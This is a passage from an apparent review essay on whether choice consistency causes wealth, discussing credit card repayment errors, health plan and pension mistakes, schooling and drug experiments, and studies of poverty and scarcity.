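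These figures also assume that people can move all their debt at once. In a simulation where people with two cards gradually improved both their repayments and their spending, the annual saving after 12 months was £58. If they improved only their repayments, the saving was about a third lower. The averages exclude many cardholders, including those with no debt. Counting them reduces the £65 average loss for people with two cards by about two-thirds.

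Gathergood and colleagues had data only on cards from five companies, which together held a little over 40% of the market. Some people could have saved more by using other cards or drawing on their savings. But cardholders as a group may get some of the money back, because companies that expect to profit from these mistakes may compete for customers with cheap introductory offers.

### Were the stakes too small to bother?

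People divided their payments between cards only slightly better when more money was at stake, which is evidence against the idea that they ignored interest rates because the savings weren't worth the effort. Where the two rates were closest, less than one percentage point apart on average, people put 21% of their total payment on the wrong card. Where the rates were furthest apart, with an average gap of 15 points, they still put 18% on the wrong card. People who made larger payments put a larger share on the wrong card, partly because the minimum payments took up less of their money.

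Experience didn't help much either. People misplaced 29% of their payments about four months after opening the more expensive card and 27% after about 11 months. It also didn't matter whether the two payments were due a day apart or more than two weeks apart, so a shortage of cash at certain times of the month doesn't explain the mistakes.

These results are evidence against the idea that people deliberately decide the savings aren't worth the attention, but people may simply never look at the rates. Card statements display the balance prominently, and many people seem to use it as a guide. If someone owes £3,000 on one card and £1,000 on another, and has £200 to pay, they tend to put about £150 on the first and £50 on the second, whichever card has the higher interest rate.

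Gathergood and colleagues call this balance matching. It predicted repayments much better than several other rules, including paying off the smallest debt first, which some financial advisers recommend. It also seems to be a lasting habit. When balance matching best described a person's repayments in one month, it did so again the next month in 83% of cases.

### Age and mortgages

If inconsistency causes errors of this kind, we might expect groups with low consistency scores to pay the most to borrow. The evidence on age only partly fits this. *The Age of Reason* (Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues, 2007) compared people of different ages in ten financial markets. Middle-aged adults borrowed at lower interest rates and paid fewer fees than younger and older adults, with the best results at about age 53. Differences in observed credit risk didn't explain the pattern.

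In the Dutch experiment, people over 65 were also less consistent than others, but those under 35 were the most consistent, so young people's expensive borrowing must have another cause, perhaps inexperience. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their data mix the effects of age with differences between generations. A higher rate isn't always the borrower's mistake, since the lender may know something about the borrower that the researchers don't.

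A small difference in mortgage rates can cost far more than the typical card mistake. On a $200,000 loan, one extra percentage point costs about $2,000 in the first year. But it is harder to show that keeping an expensive mortgage was a mistake, because refinancing means applying for a new loan, and the borrower may sensibly wait in case rates fall further. Gathergood and colleagues say the best choice of mortgage is clear in very few settings, one of which is Denmark.

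Some evidence links mortgage mistakes to other financial mistakes. According to *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance*, the economist Adam Jørring found that people who pay late fees to their bank are more likely to put card debt on the wrong card, or to keep a mortgage they would do better to refinance.

### Do the same people make both mistakes?

*Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* examines health insurance and pensions together. Leive, Friedberg and Davis had records on 16,096 employees of a large public university from 2014 to 2017. The employees could choose among three health plans with the same doctors and hospitals. Almost all of them should have preferred the high-deductible plan if they disliked risk at all, although for most it wasn't cheaper at every level of medical spending. The university also added 50 cents for each dollar that employees put into a voluntary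 pension account, up to a limit.

Of the employees who chose a dominated health plan, 36% put nothing into a voluntary account and so got no match, compared with 28% of those who chose the high-deductible plan. The difference barely changed after controlling for salary, age, sex and other characteristics. It was larger among employees over 59½, who could withdraw the money without a penalty (33% compared with 18%). At ten other universities, people in dominated health plans were 44% more likely than others to go without the match.

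The two mistakes are only weakly related, so this is not strong evidence of a general tendency to choose badly. About 94% of the employees were in a dominated health plan, so knowing that someone had made this mistake barely helped predict whether they had also made the pension mistake. The 8-point difference corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.04. By 2023, about half of employees had the high-deductible plan, so a stronger correlation was possible. In a survey that year, 19% of those in dominated plans and 12% of the others had no voluntary savings, still a correlation of only about 0.09.

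The typical employee overpaid for health insurance by about $1,350 a year, and a quarter overpaid by more than $2,000. Leive and colleagues calculate that people who overpaid and also left pension matches unclaimed gave up an average of over $7,000 in retirement savings over four years. This estimate assumes that they would have put everything they overpaid for insurance into their pension and received a match on it where possible, so it includes more than the value of the match.

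Impatience can't easily explain why people made both mistakes. Someone who wanted as much cash as possible now would skip the pension and choose the health plan with the lowest premium, and fewer than 2% of employees did this. Inertia isn't the main reason either. New employees had to choose a health plan, and over 90% of them still picked a dominated one.

In the 2023 survey of about 1,600 respondents, over 40% of those who got none of three questions about their benefits right made both mistakes, compared with fewer than 1% of those who got all three right. Leive and colleagues treat knowledge as a cause of good choices, but it may also be a result. One question was whether the money in a health savings account carries over to the next year, and people who have such an account are more likely to know. In the two experiments on pension contributions, telling people about the match had little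 or no effect.

Many of these employees were also short of money. Of those who doubted they could find $2,000 in an emergency, 31% had no voluntary pension savings, compared with 12% of the others. They were also over three times as likely to make both mistakes, although this difference halved once the researchers controlled for knowledge of benefits and financial literacy. Going without the match may be sensible for someone under 59½ with no spare cash, or for someone who can afford to save in only one account and whose spouse has a better match.

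Attention seems to matter more for health insurance than for pensions. At the end of the survey, people could earn extra money by answering harder questions about their benefits. Those who declined were more likely than the others to be in a dominated health plan (60% versus 47.5%), but about as likely to have voluntary pension savings. Lower-paid employees were more willing to try the questions but got fewer right, so their worse choices don't seem to come from a lack of effort.

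### Which of these is incoherence?

An employee who misses the match because they don't know about it or can't spare the cash may still have consistent preferences. One who procrastinates is inconsistent over time, because every day they plan to do the paperwork tomorrow, then drop the plan although nothing has changed. This inconsistency could account for the whole $507.

Balance matching is a stable rule, like always taking the lowest deductible, and someone who follows it may never contradict themselves in how they repay their cards. But putting an extra £100 on the cheaper card amounts to borrowing at 22.9% to save 16.6%. Most people would refuse that deal if a bank described it that way. If a balance matcher would refuse it too, their repayments contradict that refusal because of a framing effect. The card company then collects the difference every month, much like the trader in a money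 pump, though the loss can't exceed what the person owes.

The university survey tested for this kind of contradiction in health insurance choices. Respondents chose among the same three imaginary plans twice, once from a table of premiums and deductibles and once from a graph of total costs. About 22% picked a dominated plan from the table and then switched to the high-deductible plan when they saw the graph. In real life, 65% of these people were enrolled in a dominated plan, compared with 47% of the other respondents.

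This links a measured inconsistency to a real and costly choice, but part of the link follows from how the groups were defined. Everyone who switched in this way had first picked a dominated plan, while "everyone else" includes many people who never picked one. It also includes people who chose a dominated plan both times and so were perfectly consistent. Testing whether inconsistency itself is costly would require comparing the switchers with this last group, who may well be losing more.

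## Is it inconsistency or ability? Evidence from schooling and experiments

People who reason well tend to choose more consistently and earn more, so consistency and wealth could be linked even if inconsistent choices never cost anyone money. Schooling could also create this link, since it may make people more consistent and helps them get better-paid jobs.

The connection between intelligence and good choices appears early in life. Flouri, Moulton and Ploubidis (2018), in *The role of intelligence in decision‐making in early adolescence*, studied 12,514 British children who played a betting game at age 11. The more intelligent children made better decisions, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the children. Few 11-year-olds have had much money to manage, so financial experience is unlikely to explain this.

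### Three causal pictures

Ability, meaning general skill at reasoning, could be connected to consistency and wealth in three ways. Each leads to different predictions.

| | Common cause | Channel | Separate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | Ability raises consistency and, by another route, wealth | Ability raises consistency, which raises wealth | Consistency raises wealth and doesn't depend on ability |
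| Link between consistency and wealth among equally able people | None | Remains | Remains |
| Consistency when schooling raises ability | Rises | Rises | Stays the same |
| Wealth when only consistency rises | Stays the same | Rises | Rises |

All three could be partly true. Ability might make people richer mainly through better jobs and slightly through better choices, while some people choose consistently just because they pay attention.

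Testing the prediction about equally able people requires a good measure of ability. The Cognitive Reflection Test in the Dutch study and the reasoning test in the Pittsburgh study were too rough for this, so the links that remained after controlling for them may still come from ability. An experiment that randomly gives some people more schooling avoids this problem. But it can't distinguish a common cause from a channel, because schooling would raise consistency in either case.

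### Paying for girls' schooling in Malawi

In Malawi, primary school is free but secondary school costs $60 to $100 a year, and many girls drop out when the fees begin. In a trial published in *Science* in 2018, Kim, Choi (who led the Dutch experiment) and colleagues tested whether paying the fees would improve girls' decisions as well as their schooling. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised experiments, summarises the trial in *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*.

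In 2012, the researchers randomly chose classrooms in 33 public schools, paid a year's fees for the girls in them, and gave each girl a small cash stipend. The support was worth about $70 per girl, and a girl kept it only while she stayed in school. The study of decision-making covered 2,812 girls who had been in 9th or 10th grade. Four years later, these girls divided money between two uncertain payments, as in the Dutch experiment, and between earlier and later payments.

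The programme had its main effects on 9th graders. They missed 1.5 fewer days of school than the comparison group, were 8.3 percentage points less likely to drop out, and were 14.1 points more likely to pass the national exam at the end of 10th grade. Four years later, their consistency scores (on a scale of 0 to 100) were 3.3 points higher in the risk task and 3.1 higher in the time task. J-PAL reports no effect on the decisions of 10th graders, who had also gained less at school. An earlier conference abstract, *Can Financial Education Support Increase Economic Rationality?*, reports a 4.6-point improvement in their exam passes, against 12.9 points for 9th graders.

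Consistency therefore rose in the grade where schooling improved most, as expected if schooling was the cause. But the gain is surprisingly large. If it came only from the girls whom the programme kept in school, each would have had to gain about 40 points (3.3/0.083). That is hardly possible, since the comparison group averaged roughly 83 and even simulated random choosers averaged 66 on the Dutch budgets. If it came only from girls who passed the exam because of the programme, each would have had to gain about 23 points, which is also hard to believe.

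Either the estimate is too high, or many girls who would have stayed in school and passed anyway also became more consistent, perhaps because they studied harder or worried less about fees. The trial measured the combined effect of money and schooling, so lessons may explain only part of the improvement in consistency.

Measured changes in preferences, cognitive ability and personality explained about a third of the improvement in decisions. The rest might be a direct effect on consistency, or it might come from abilities that the tests measured badly, which is also a problem in the Dutch regression.

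### An extra year of school in England

England raised its school-leaving age from 15 to 16 in 1972, which allows a different test. *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* explains that the change applied to children born after September 1, 1957, so a child born a day earlier could still leave at 15. People born just before and just after that date should be alike in every other way, so comparing them is almost as good as running a randomised trial.

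In *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality*, Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce (2019) surveyed 2,700 people born within three years of the reform's cut-off date, who each made 25 paid choices about risk. The reform had given the younger group more education and more qualifications and had affected their incomes, but Banks and colleagues found no effect on the quality of their decisions.

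So schooling can change people's incomes without changing their consistency by any amount this study could detect. Qualifications that lead to better jobs would be enough to explain that. The result is also some evidence against reverse causation, since a change in income didn't detectably change how consistently people chose.

### Why the two results may differ

The English reform mostly affected teenagers who wanted to leave school but had to stay another year. The Malawian programme helped girls who had already chosen secondary school but might not have been able to afford it. A year of schooling may have a larger effect on students who want to be there.

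The two studies also measured decisions at very different ages. The Malawian girls took the tests four years after the programme, while the English participants were in their fifties or early sixties. An early advantage could disappear over four decades as people who left school at 15 learn from work and managing their own money. *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* found no lasting effect of the same reform in brain scans, but brain scans don't measure how well people choose.

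The English study may also have been too small. If scores in England vary as much as in the Netherlands, with a standard deviation of 13 points, and the analysis allows for a separate age trend on each side of the cut-off, the standard error of the difference at the cut-off would be about 1 point (4 × 13/√2,700). The study would then probably fail to detect a difference of less than about 3 points.

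Only about a third of pupils got more schooling because of the reform, since the rest would have stayed anyway. A difference of 3 points between the two groups would therefore require a gain of 8 or 9 points for each pupil affected. In the Dutch data, the gap between the least and the most educated was only 2.6 points. The English result rules out a very large benefit from one more year of school, but a modest one could easily have gone unnoticed.

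*Financial Education and Intertemporal Choice in Adolescence* (2015) found that financial education made teenagers' paid choices between earlier and later money fit the law of demand better, meaning that they took less of something when its price rose. This may only show that lessons about money made a task about money more familiar. A person can also break the law of demand without violating GARP.

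### Simple rules and deliberate coin flips

These studies all treat a higher score as better decision-making. The economist Daniele Caliari argues that the usual scores mix consistency with other properties of choice, and that those properties, rather than consistency, may be correlated with ability. *Rationality is not consistency* (Caliari, 2023) separates consistency axioms, which only forbid contradictions, from preference axioms, which restrict what people may want.

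The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference is a consistency axiom. In its simplest form, it requires that if someone picks A when B is on the menu, they never pick B when A is on the menu. A diner violates it by picking soup from a menu of soup, salad and pasta, but picking salad once the pasta has run out. The axiom doesn't assume that soup is better than salad, or that anyone should want more of either.

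GARP scores from budget experiments depend on the further assumption that people prefer more money to less. Suppose someone chooses (2,4) at prices (1,2) and (4,2) at prices (2,1), and has to spend the whole budget each time, as is usual in these experiments. Then (4,2) was not available the first time and (2,4) was not available the second, so the choices conflict only under that assumption. Someone with the odd but stable aim of making the two accounts add up to exactly 6 would make both choices and still get a CCEI of 0.8.

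A low score can therefore mean that a person contradicted themselves, or that they didn't choose the option that paid more, perhaps because they misunderstood the task. If able people misunderstand less often, they will score higher even if they are no more consistent than anyone else.

Some of the earlier results fit this argument. In the Dutch data, the education gap more than doubled when the score also penalised dominated gambles. Among the Chinese supermarket customers, reasoning ability predicted how well people avoided dominated gambles but not their CCEI. The Dutch wealth result fits less well, because adding the stricter score to the ordinary one did not improve the prediction of wealth.

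To isolate consistency, Caliari (2026), in *On the relation between rationality and consistency*, scored people on the Weak Axiom in an experiment. The correlation between consistency and ability was ambiguous, because less sophisticated people often looked consistent by following simple rules, while more sophisticated people looked inconsistent because they deliberately randomised. The paper's 2023 version found no evidence that consistency alone is a sign of ability, but suggestive evidence that obeying some preference axioms is.

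Someone who always picks the lottery with the largest top prize will never violate the Weak Axiom if no two lotteries have the same top prize, although they may take some very poor gambles. A more thoughtful person may notice that two lotteries are about equally good and flip a coin each time. They will reverse their choice half the time and lose almost nothing. In a sample with both kinds of people, the less able could easily score higher on consistency.

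People may have good reasons to randomise. *Stochastic choice and preferences* mentions hedging between options and limiting regret. In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had people make the same choice twenty times at once, and those who mixed their answers in one setting tended to do so in others. But many of them also mixed when one option dominated the other, which costs money, so randomising isn't always sophisticated.

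Other evidence goes against Caliari's account more directly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that a taste for randomising couldn't explain how often people reversed their choices. Dohmen and Gerasimou also used menus of lotteries instead of budget lines, and in their data more consistent people had higher cognitive ability. Reversals were common there too, with over 70% of subjects violating the Weak Axiom in an earlier version of the study, *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024). If most of those reversals had come from able people randomising deliberately, the correlation between consistency and ability should have been negative.

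Caliari's distinction is still useful whichever way the correlation goes in a given experiment. The CCEI reflects both whether people contradict themselves and whether they understood that more money was on offer, so a link between ability and the CCEI doesn't show that able people contradict themselves less.

### Raising attention with a drug

If consistency depended only on ability, a person's score could change only if their ability did. In *Improving Rationality by Increasing Attention* (2025), Chung, Doren and colleagues tried to change people's scores by improving their attention. In a double-blind experiment, they gave each of 160 healthy adults in Zurich a placebo or one of three drugs: reboxetine (which acts on noradrenaline), methylphenidate (Ritalin) or nicotine.

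Participants then divided each of 20 budgets, modelled on the Malawian ones, between two equally likely accounts, choosing from 11 possible splits. They were paid for one randomly selected decision from the session.

| | Reboxetine | Methylphenidate | Nicotine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominated choices | 1.9% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| People who made none (out of 40) | 34 | 30 | 29 | 25 |

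Reboxetine had the clearest effect. Compared with the placebo, it prevented roughly one dominated choice for every three people. This is similar to the effect of the Malawian programme, which reduced dominated choices among 9th graders by 1.8 percentage points, according to Chung and colleagues. They knew of no other study that had experimentally made people more rational.

Controlling for age, sex and cortisol more than doubles the estimated effect of reboxetine to 3.3 points, almost as large as the placebo rate itself. The researchers controlled for cortisol because reboxetine raises this stress hormone, which may itself affect choices. But controlling for something the drug changes can bias the estimate, and the result no longer measures the drug's overall effect. The small raw difference is therefore the safer figure.

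The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first looks. In the reboxetine group, 34 people made no dominated choices, compared with 25 in the placebo group, a difference with a p-value of about 0.04. That isn't very strong for a study with three drugs and several measures of rationality, especially since the researchers hadn't registered a definite list of measures in advance. GARP violations and the CCEI also improved significantly with the controls. But Chung and colleagues used the stricter mirror-image versions of both, which also count dominated choices, so these results partly repeat the first finding. On another index, the reboxetine group looked slightly less rational than the placebo group, but the difference wasn't significant.

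Eye-tracking supports the attention explanation. People on reboxetine looked at undominated options sooner and for longer, but they didn't take longer to decide. These gaze measures weren't preregistered, so the findings need to be tested again.

If the effect is real, people can choose better within hours, without schooling and presumably with much the same intelligence. Consistency could therefore be a separate cause of wealth. But the clearest improvement was in respect for dominance, which Caliari classes as a preference axiom, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone became better off outside the laboratory.

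### The missing test

None of these experiments changes consistency alone and then follows people's wealth or health. Such an experiment is needed because it would distinguish a common cause from the other two explanations without relying on a good measure of ability.

The Malawi trial has some of what such a test requires. According to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their experiments, the researchers planned to measure HIV and herpes infections as well as consistency. They surveyed participants again by phone in 2017 and 2019 about work, training, marriage and contraception. In 2019 they also offered a free pack of multivitamins, worth about $10, to see who would travel to collect it.

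Even a clear improvement in these outcomes wouldn't show that consistency caused it. The girls had also received money and were more likely to have passed an exam, and either could lead to a better job or better health. Researchers could check whether the girls whose scores rose most also had the best outcomes, but ability could explain that pattern too.

The effect on wealth would probably also be too small to detect. In the Dutch regression, a consistency score 3.3 points higher goes with about 4.5% more wealth (1.35 × 0.033). If that link were entirely causal, and wealth varied as much as it does among Dutch households with similar characteristics, an experiment would need about 40,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A drug that works for a few hours could hardly affect lifetime wealth.

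A more practical study would focus on a single large decision where researchers already know how much a mistake costs. For example, shortly before employees choose a health plan, researchers could have a randomly chosen group practise spotting and correcting contradictions in their own choices, without teaching them anything about insurance. If that group then chose fewer dominated plans, consistency would be a plausible reason. The Wisconsin trial was similar, but its video and graphs explained the plans themselves, so it tested the effect of knowledge.

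## Does poverty make people choose inconsistently?

Wealthy people may choose more consistently because they are wealthy. Someone worrying about the rent may make mistakes they wouldn't otherwise make. That alone could produce the link between consistency and wealth in the Dutch data.

### The scarcity hypothesis

The best-known account of how poverty could make people choose inconsistently is the scarcity hypothesis. *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2013) argues that people can pay attention to only a few things at once. Those who are short of money keep thinking about bills and debts, which leaves less attention for everything else. Mani and colleagues compare a person in this position to an air traffic controller who concentrates on a possible collision and neglects the other planes. On this view, the same thing would happen to anyone who ran short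 of money, and it would stop when money arrived.

Discussions of scarcity often merge how well people do on cognitive tests, what they prefer (for example, how impatient they are), and how consistently they choose. These can change separately. A distracted person may do badly on a reasoning test but still rank the same lotteries in the same order every time. Someone who takes $100 today over $120 next month because the rent is due has become less patient but hasn't chosen inconsistently. Poverty can explain the Dutch link only if it makes people choose less consistently.

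Scarcity theory doesn't clearly predict that poverty makes people choose inconsistently. According to *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences*, the theory holds that a lack of money makes people more impatient and more risk-averse, but also that it makes them think more about trade-offs, so their consumption choices become more consistent.

### Shoppers and sugarcane farmers

Mani and colleagues tested the effect on cognitive performance in two ways. They first ran experiments at a New Jersey mall with shoppers whose median household income was about $70,000. Each shopper read about four imaginary money problems, such as a car that needed repairs. A random half of the shoppers got expensive problems (a $1,500 repair), and the rest got cheap ones ($150). While thinking about each problem, the shoppers did some Raven's matrices and a test of cognitive control that required quick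 key presses, often against their first impulse.

The richer and poorer halves of the sample did about equally well on both tests when the money problems involved small sums. When the sums were large, the poorer half did much worse, while the richer half did as well as before. The effect was about 0.9 standard deviations, or 13 IQ points, which Mani and colleagues say is comparable to the effect of losing a night's sleep. They got similar results when they paid people for correct answers, and when people finished each money problem before starting the tests.

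The second study followed 464 sugarcane farmers in Tamil Nadu, India. These farmers are paid once a year, so they are poor before the harvest and much better off after it. The sugar mills stagger the harvest over several months, which let the researchers separate the effect of being paid from the effect of the season.

| | Before harvest | After harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Had pawned something in the past 15 days | 78% | 4% |
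| Had a loan | 99% | 13% |
| Raven's matrices, correct out of 10 | 4.35 | 5.45 |
| Time taken on an attention test | 146 seconds | 131 seconds |
| Errors on the attention test | 5.93 | 5.16 |

Hard work in the fields doesn't seem to explain the difference. Many of the farmers had finished harvesting by the first survey but hadn't yet been paid, and the results for this group were almost the same.

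Wicherts and Zand Scholten (2013), in *Comment on "Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function"*, criticised both studies. In the mall experiments, Mani and colleagues split people into rich and poor at the median, which treats someone just below the middle the same as someone far below it. When Wicherts and Zand Scholten used people's actual incomes instead, the effect of money worries on Raven's scores no longer differed significantly with income in any of the three main experiments. They also found that the cognitive control test was too easy. More than half of the richer group got at least 11 of the 12 items right, so the test could have missed an effect of money worries on that group.

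In *Response to Comment on "Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function"* (2013), Mani and colleagues reply that the difference between rich and poor is reliable across the experiments even when the analysis uses actual incomes. The critics' own figures support this. Their three p-values are 0.08, 0.32 and 0.16, but all three estimates are in the same direction, and combining them with Stouffer's method, a standard technique, gives a p-value of about 0.02. However, the estimate was about the same size in a fourth experiment whose problems had nothing to do with money. That experiment had only 39 participants, too few to show whether money worries matter more than other hard problems.

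Practice can't explain most of the farmers' improvement, even though they took the same tests twice and people with little schooling improve especially quickly on Raven's matrices. To check for practice effects, Mani and colleagues tested 100 farmers for the first time after the harvest. These farmers did about as well on Raven's matrices and were about as fast on the attention test as those taking the tests again. A comparison group of 100 could still miss a small effect.

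In 2021, O'Donnell and colleagues repeated 20 published studies on the psychology of scarcity. Some results clearly held up, while others clearly failed. The harvest study is stronger evidence than the mall experiments because the farmers' money problems were real, but neither measured whether people's choices were consistent.

### Before and after payday

Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) measured this in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*. They recruited 3,821 Americans with household incomes of up to $40,000 and found out when each expected their next large payment. They then randomly assigned people to receive a survey either in the week before that payday or just after it.

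The researchers ran two studies with different panels. In the second and larger one, 1,119 people made 25 choices like those in the Dutch experiment. The median bank balance was $1,000 in the before-payday group and $1,500 in the after-payday group, and median spending over the past week was $400 and $600, respectively. The first study included two other checks on consistency. One tested whether people put at least as much money into a later payment when the interest rate rose. The other asked people to choose between a short survey soon and a longer one later, and checked whether they switched at most once as the short survey got longer.

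| Measure | After payday | Difference before payday | 95% confidence interval (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI (0 to 100) | 85 | 0 | −2 to 2 |
| CCEI with mirror-image choices | 73 | −1 | −4 to 2 |
| Responded consistently to interest rates | 84% | −2 points | −5 to 1 |
| Switched surveys at most once | 89% | −2 points | −6 to 2 |

None of these differences is significant, although three of the four lean slightly towards worse choices before payday. In the Dutch experiment, people in the lowest income group scored 3.3 points below those in the highest. The payday result for the CCEI is precise enough to indicate that a temporary shortage of cash of this kind doesn't cause a gap that large.

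The before-payday group also did about as well as the after-payday group on tests of attention, working memory and cognitive reflection. One was a version of the attention test that the Indian farmers had taken. The farmers were about 19% slower before the harvest than after it. The Americans were 0.3% faster before payday, and the confidence interval rules out a slowdown of more than about 2%.

Only time preference changed. People divided $500 between an earlier and a later payment, and the earlier one was due either that day or in four weeks. Making the earlier payment due that day increased the amount people put into it by about $11 more in the before-payday group than in the after-payday group. This looks like present bias, and it fits the view of Haushofer and Fehr (2014) that poverty causes stress, which may make people more short-sighted and more averse to risk.

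But people may simply have needed the money. If a shortage of cash had weakened their self-control, they should also have been more inclined to put off unpleasant work, but they weren't when choosing between surveys. The stronger preference for immediate money also appeared mainly among people without a credit card, who would find it harder to borrow until payday, although the difference between them and cardholders wasn't significant. The before-payday and after-payday groups didn't differ in how much risk they took. Carvalho and colleagues conclude that a shortage of cash, rather than weaker self-control, explains the before-payday group's choices.

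### Was payday a big enough change?

The shortage of money in the week before payday may be too mild to test the hypothesis. Everyone in the study had a low income, so it compared poor people who had slightly different amounts of money. Participants also knew when the next payment would come. In the second study, the median person in the before-payday group answered about six days before payday, and the shortage may have become worse after that.

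The harvest was a bigger change than payday for people's debts, but not for their spending. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that people in their second study spent 48% less on average before payday. In an earlier pilot of the harvest study, farmers spent 10% less on average before the harvest, or 30% less counting only everyday goods and services other than food. But almost all the farmers got out of debt after the harvest, and nothing like that happens to most Americans on payday.

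The hypothesis is about preoccupation with money, so it also matters whether people felt more financial strain before payday. In the first payday study, they did not seem to. In the second, the before-payday group reported more money worries on all five questions, but only two of the differences were significant. The results were no different for people whose circumstances changed more, such as those who couldn't easily raise $2,000 in an emergency. That group's median weekly spending was half as high before payday as after, but they were no slower on the attention test before payday.

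However, a brief and expected change in cash can affect people's work. In *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?*, Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues (2024) hired 408 poor men in rural India for two weeks to make disposable plates from leaves, and paid them for each plate. Four days before the end, a randomly chosen group got the wages they had earned so far, while the others got everything on the last day. The total pay and the rate per plate were the same for both groups.

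The men who received money early used much of it to pay off debts and buy household essentials. Starting the next day, they made 6.9% more plates than the others (p = 0.02), with the gain concentrated among the poorest men. The researchers also counted careless mistakes from the leaves, stitches and stray holes in the finished plates. The men paid early seemed to make fewer of them, though the evidence was weak for the whole group (p = 0.09) and clearer for the poorest men (p = 0.04). Raising the rate per plate made people work faster without reducing their mistakes, so the early payment probably did more than motivate them.

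Kaur and colleagues suggest several reasons their result differs from the payday study: their workers may have been poorer, the early wages may have relieved more of their worries, and the two studies measured different things. Their evidence makes it more plausible that money worries cause lapses of attention, but the experiment didn't test how consistently the men made choices. Making a plate is a task with a right answer, so a distracted worker who misplaces a stitch has made a mistake without contradicting a preference.

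### Trading salt for washing powder

Farmers in Zambia seemed to choose better when they were poorer. Fehr, Fink and Jack (*Poor and Rational*, 2022) analysed 5,842 decisions about whether to trade one household item for another. This is a different Fehr from the one who wrote about stress. The figures below come from the paper's 2020 working version.

Halfway through a long survey, the interviewer gave each farmer one of two items of similar value, such as a packet of washing powder or a packet of salt. At the end, the farmer could swap it for the other. Because the researchers assigned the items at random, half of the farmers should have wanted to swap, whatever their tastes. For example, if 60% prefer washing powder, then 60% of those given salt should swap and 40% of those given powder should swap, which averages to 50% if the two groups are the same size.

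Only 35% swapped. About 15 in every 100 farmers kept an item they wouldn't have chosen if offered both. This tendency to keep whatever one has is called an exchange asymmetry, or the endowment effect. It is a form of inconsistency because someone who would keep either the salt or the powder, whichever they were given, isn't following a single ranking of the two. Employees who stay in an old health plan show similar inertia, but these farmers could switch with almost no effort.

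Fehr and colleagues compared farmers with more and less money in three ways:

- **Wealth.** The poorest fifth of households were about 5 percentage points more likely to swap than the richest fifth, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.12).
- **Season.** About 30% swapped after the 2014 harvest. In the following hungry season, when food and savings run low, the share was roughly 10 points higher, and it fell again after the next harvest.
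- **Loans.** In randomly chosen villages, households could borrow cash or maize during the hungry season. Those who had received a loan in the previous two to three weeks were about 18 points less likely to swap than households in villages without loans. The difference disappeared within weeks, as did most of the loan's effect on how much people ate.

Each comparison has a weakness. Richer and poorer households differ in many ways, other things change with the seasons, and the loan estimate is imprecise. But all three point in the same direction, so scarcity probably did not make these farmers more prone to the endowment effect.

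It is less certain that the farmers were choosing more carefully in the hungry season. A farmer who decided at random whether to swap would swap half the time and so appear to have no endowment effect. Not all the trades were random, since farmers who had plenty of an item at home were more likely to give it up. But the researchers asked about these stocks only after the harvests, so this doesn't show that the extra swaps in the hungry season were well considered.

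### Why higher stakes could sharpen choice

If the hungry farmers did choose better, the reason may be that the choice mattered more to them. Suppose a farmer would gain 1 kwacha in value by swapping, but after the harvest, thinking about the decision feels as bad as losing 1.5 kwacha. The farmer doesn't think about it and keeps what they have. In the hungry season, each kwacha matters twice as much, so the same gain matters as much as 2 kwacha did after the harvest. That outweighs the effort, so the farmer thinks about it and swaps. Economists call this weighing of gain against effort rational inattention.

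Fehr and colleagues tested this by raising the stakes without making anyone poorer. After the 2015 harvest, they offered some farmers a choice between a solar lamp and 80 kwacha in cash, worth over 20 times as much as the usual items. These farmers were about 10 percentage points more likely to swap, an increase similar to that in the hungry season. Their swapping rate wasn't significantly below the expected 50%. Higher stakes alone can therefore increase swapping about as much as scarcity does.

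The farmers also took cognitive tests. Richer households scored higher, even though they were, if anything, less likely to swap. In the hungry season, scores on Raven's matrices didn't fall, and scores on the simplest attention tasks rose. This conflicts with the Indian harvest result. Fehr and colleagues point out that the Indian study couldn't control for practice at the tests as theirs did. But practice doesn't fully explain the conflict, since the Zambian scores were no lower in the hungry season even without this control.

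Supporters of scarcity theory explain good choices under scarcity differently. They argue that people who lack money focus on immediate needs and neglect everything else, which they call tunnelling. On this view, a poor person would choose better between salt and washing powder but might ignore the interest rate on a loan. The main direct evidence for this combination comes from experiments with computer games that Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir published in 2012. In one game, "poor" players had 3 shots at a set of targets on each level and "rich" players had 15. Some players could borrow shots from later levels, losing two future shots for each one borrowed. The poor players scored more points per shot but borrowed a larger share of their budget (24% compared with 2%).

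*Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (Tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan, 2026) shows that the rules of the game can explain both results. Targets disappeared when hit, so later shots on a level earned fewer points, and rich players took more of these later shots. On the first three shots, the two groups scored about the same. Poor players ran out of shots and had to decide whether to borrow on 45% of levels, compared with 2% for rich players. Poor players declined to borrow 31% of the time they faced this decision, while rich players never declined.

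In real borrowing, too, poor people may take out expensive loans more often because they run out of money more often, even if they decide just as carefully each time. Loan records can't separate this explanation from less careful decisions unless they also show who needed a loan.

### Could wealth still explain the Dutch result?

The evidence that scarcity does harm is strongest for cognitive performance, but even there the Indian results conflict with those from the United States and Zambia. The payday results suggest that impatience reflects a need for cash rather than a change in character. The payday study found no clear effect on consistency, and the Zambian farmers, if anything, chose more consistently when they were poorer. Among the Danish shoppers Crawford and Pless studied, those who worried more about money had slightly higher consistency scores.

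A temporary shortage of money is therefore unlikely to make people much less consistent. But a very small effect of wealth on consistency could produce the whole Dutch link, because the two share only about 1.1% of their remaining variation when the other characteristics are held constant. A one-unit rise in the logarithm of wealth would only have to raise the CCEI by about 0.011/1.35, or 0.008. Doubling a household's wealth would then raise its score by about 0.6 points out of 100 (0.69 × 0.008 ≈ 0.006).

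The payday study could not have detected an effect that small. If bank balances affected consistency at this rate, having $1,500 instead of $1,000 would change the score by about 0.3 points, and the study's margin of error was about 2 points. The study of the English school-leaving reform, which changed people's incomes without detectably changing their decisions, would also have missed it. These studies rule out large effects of money on consistency, but a small effect would be enough to explain the Dutch result.

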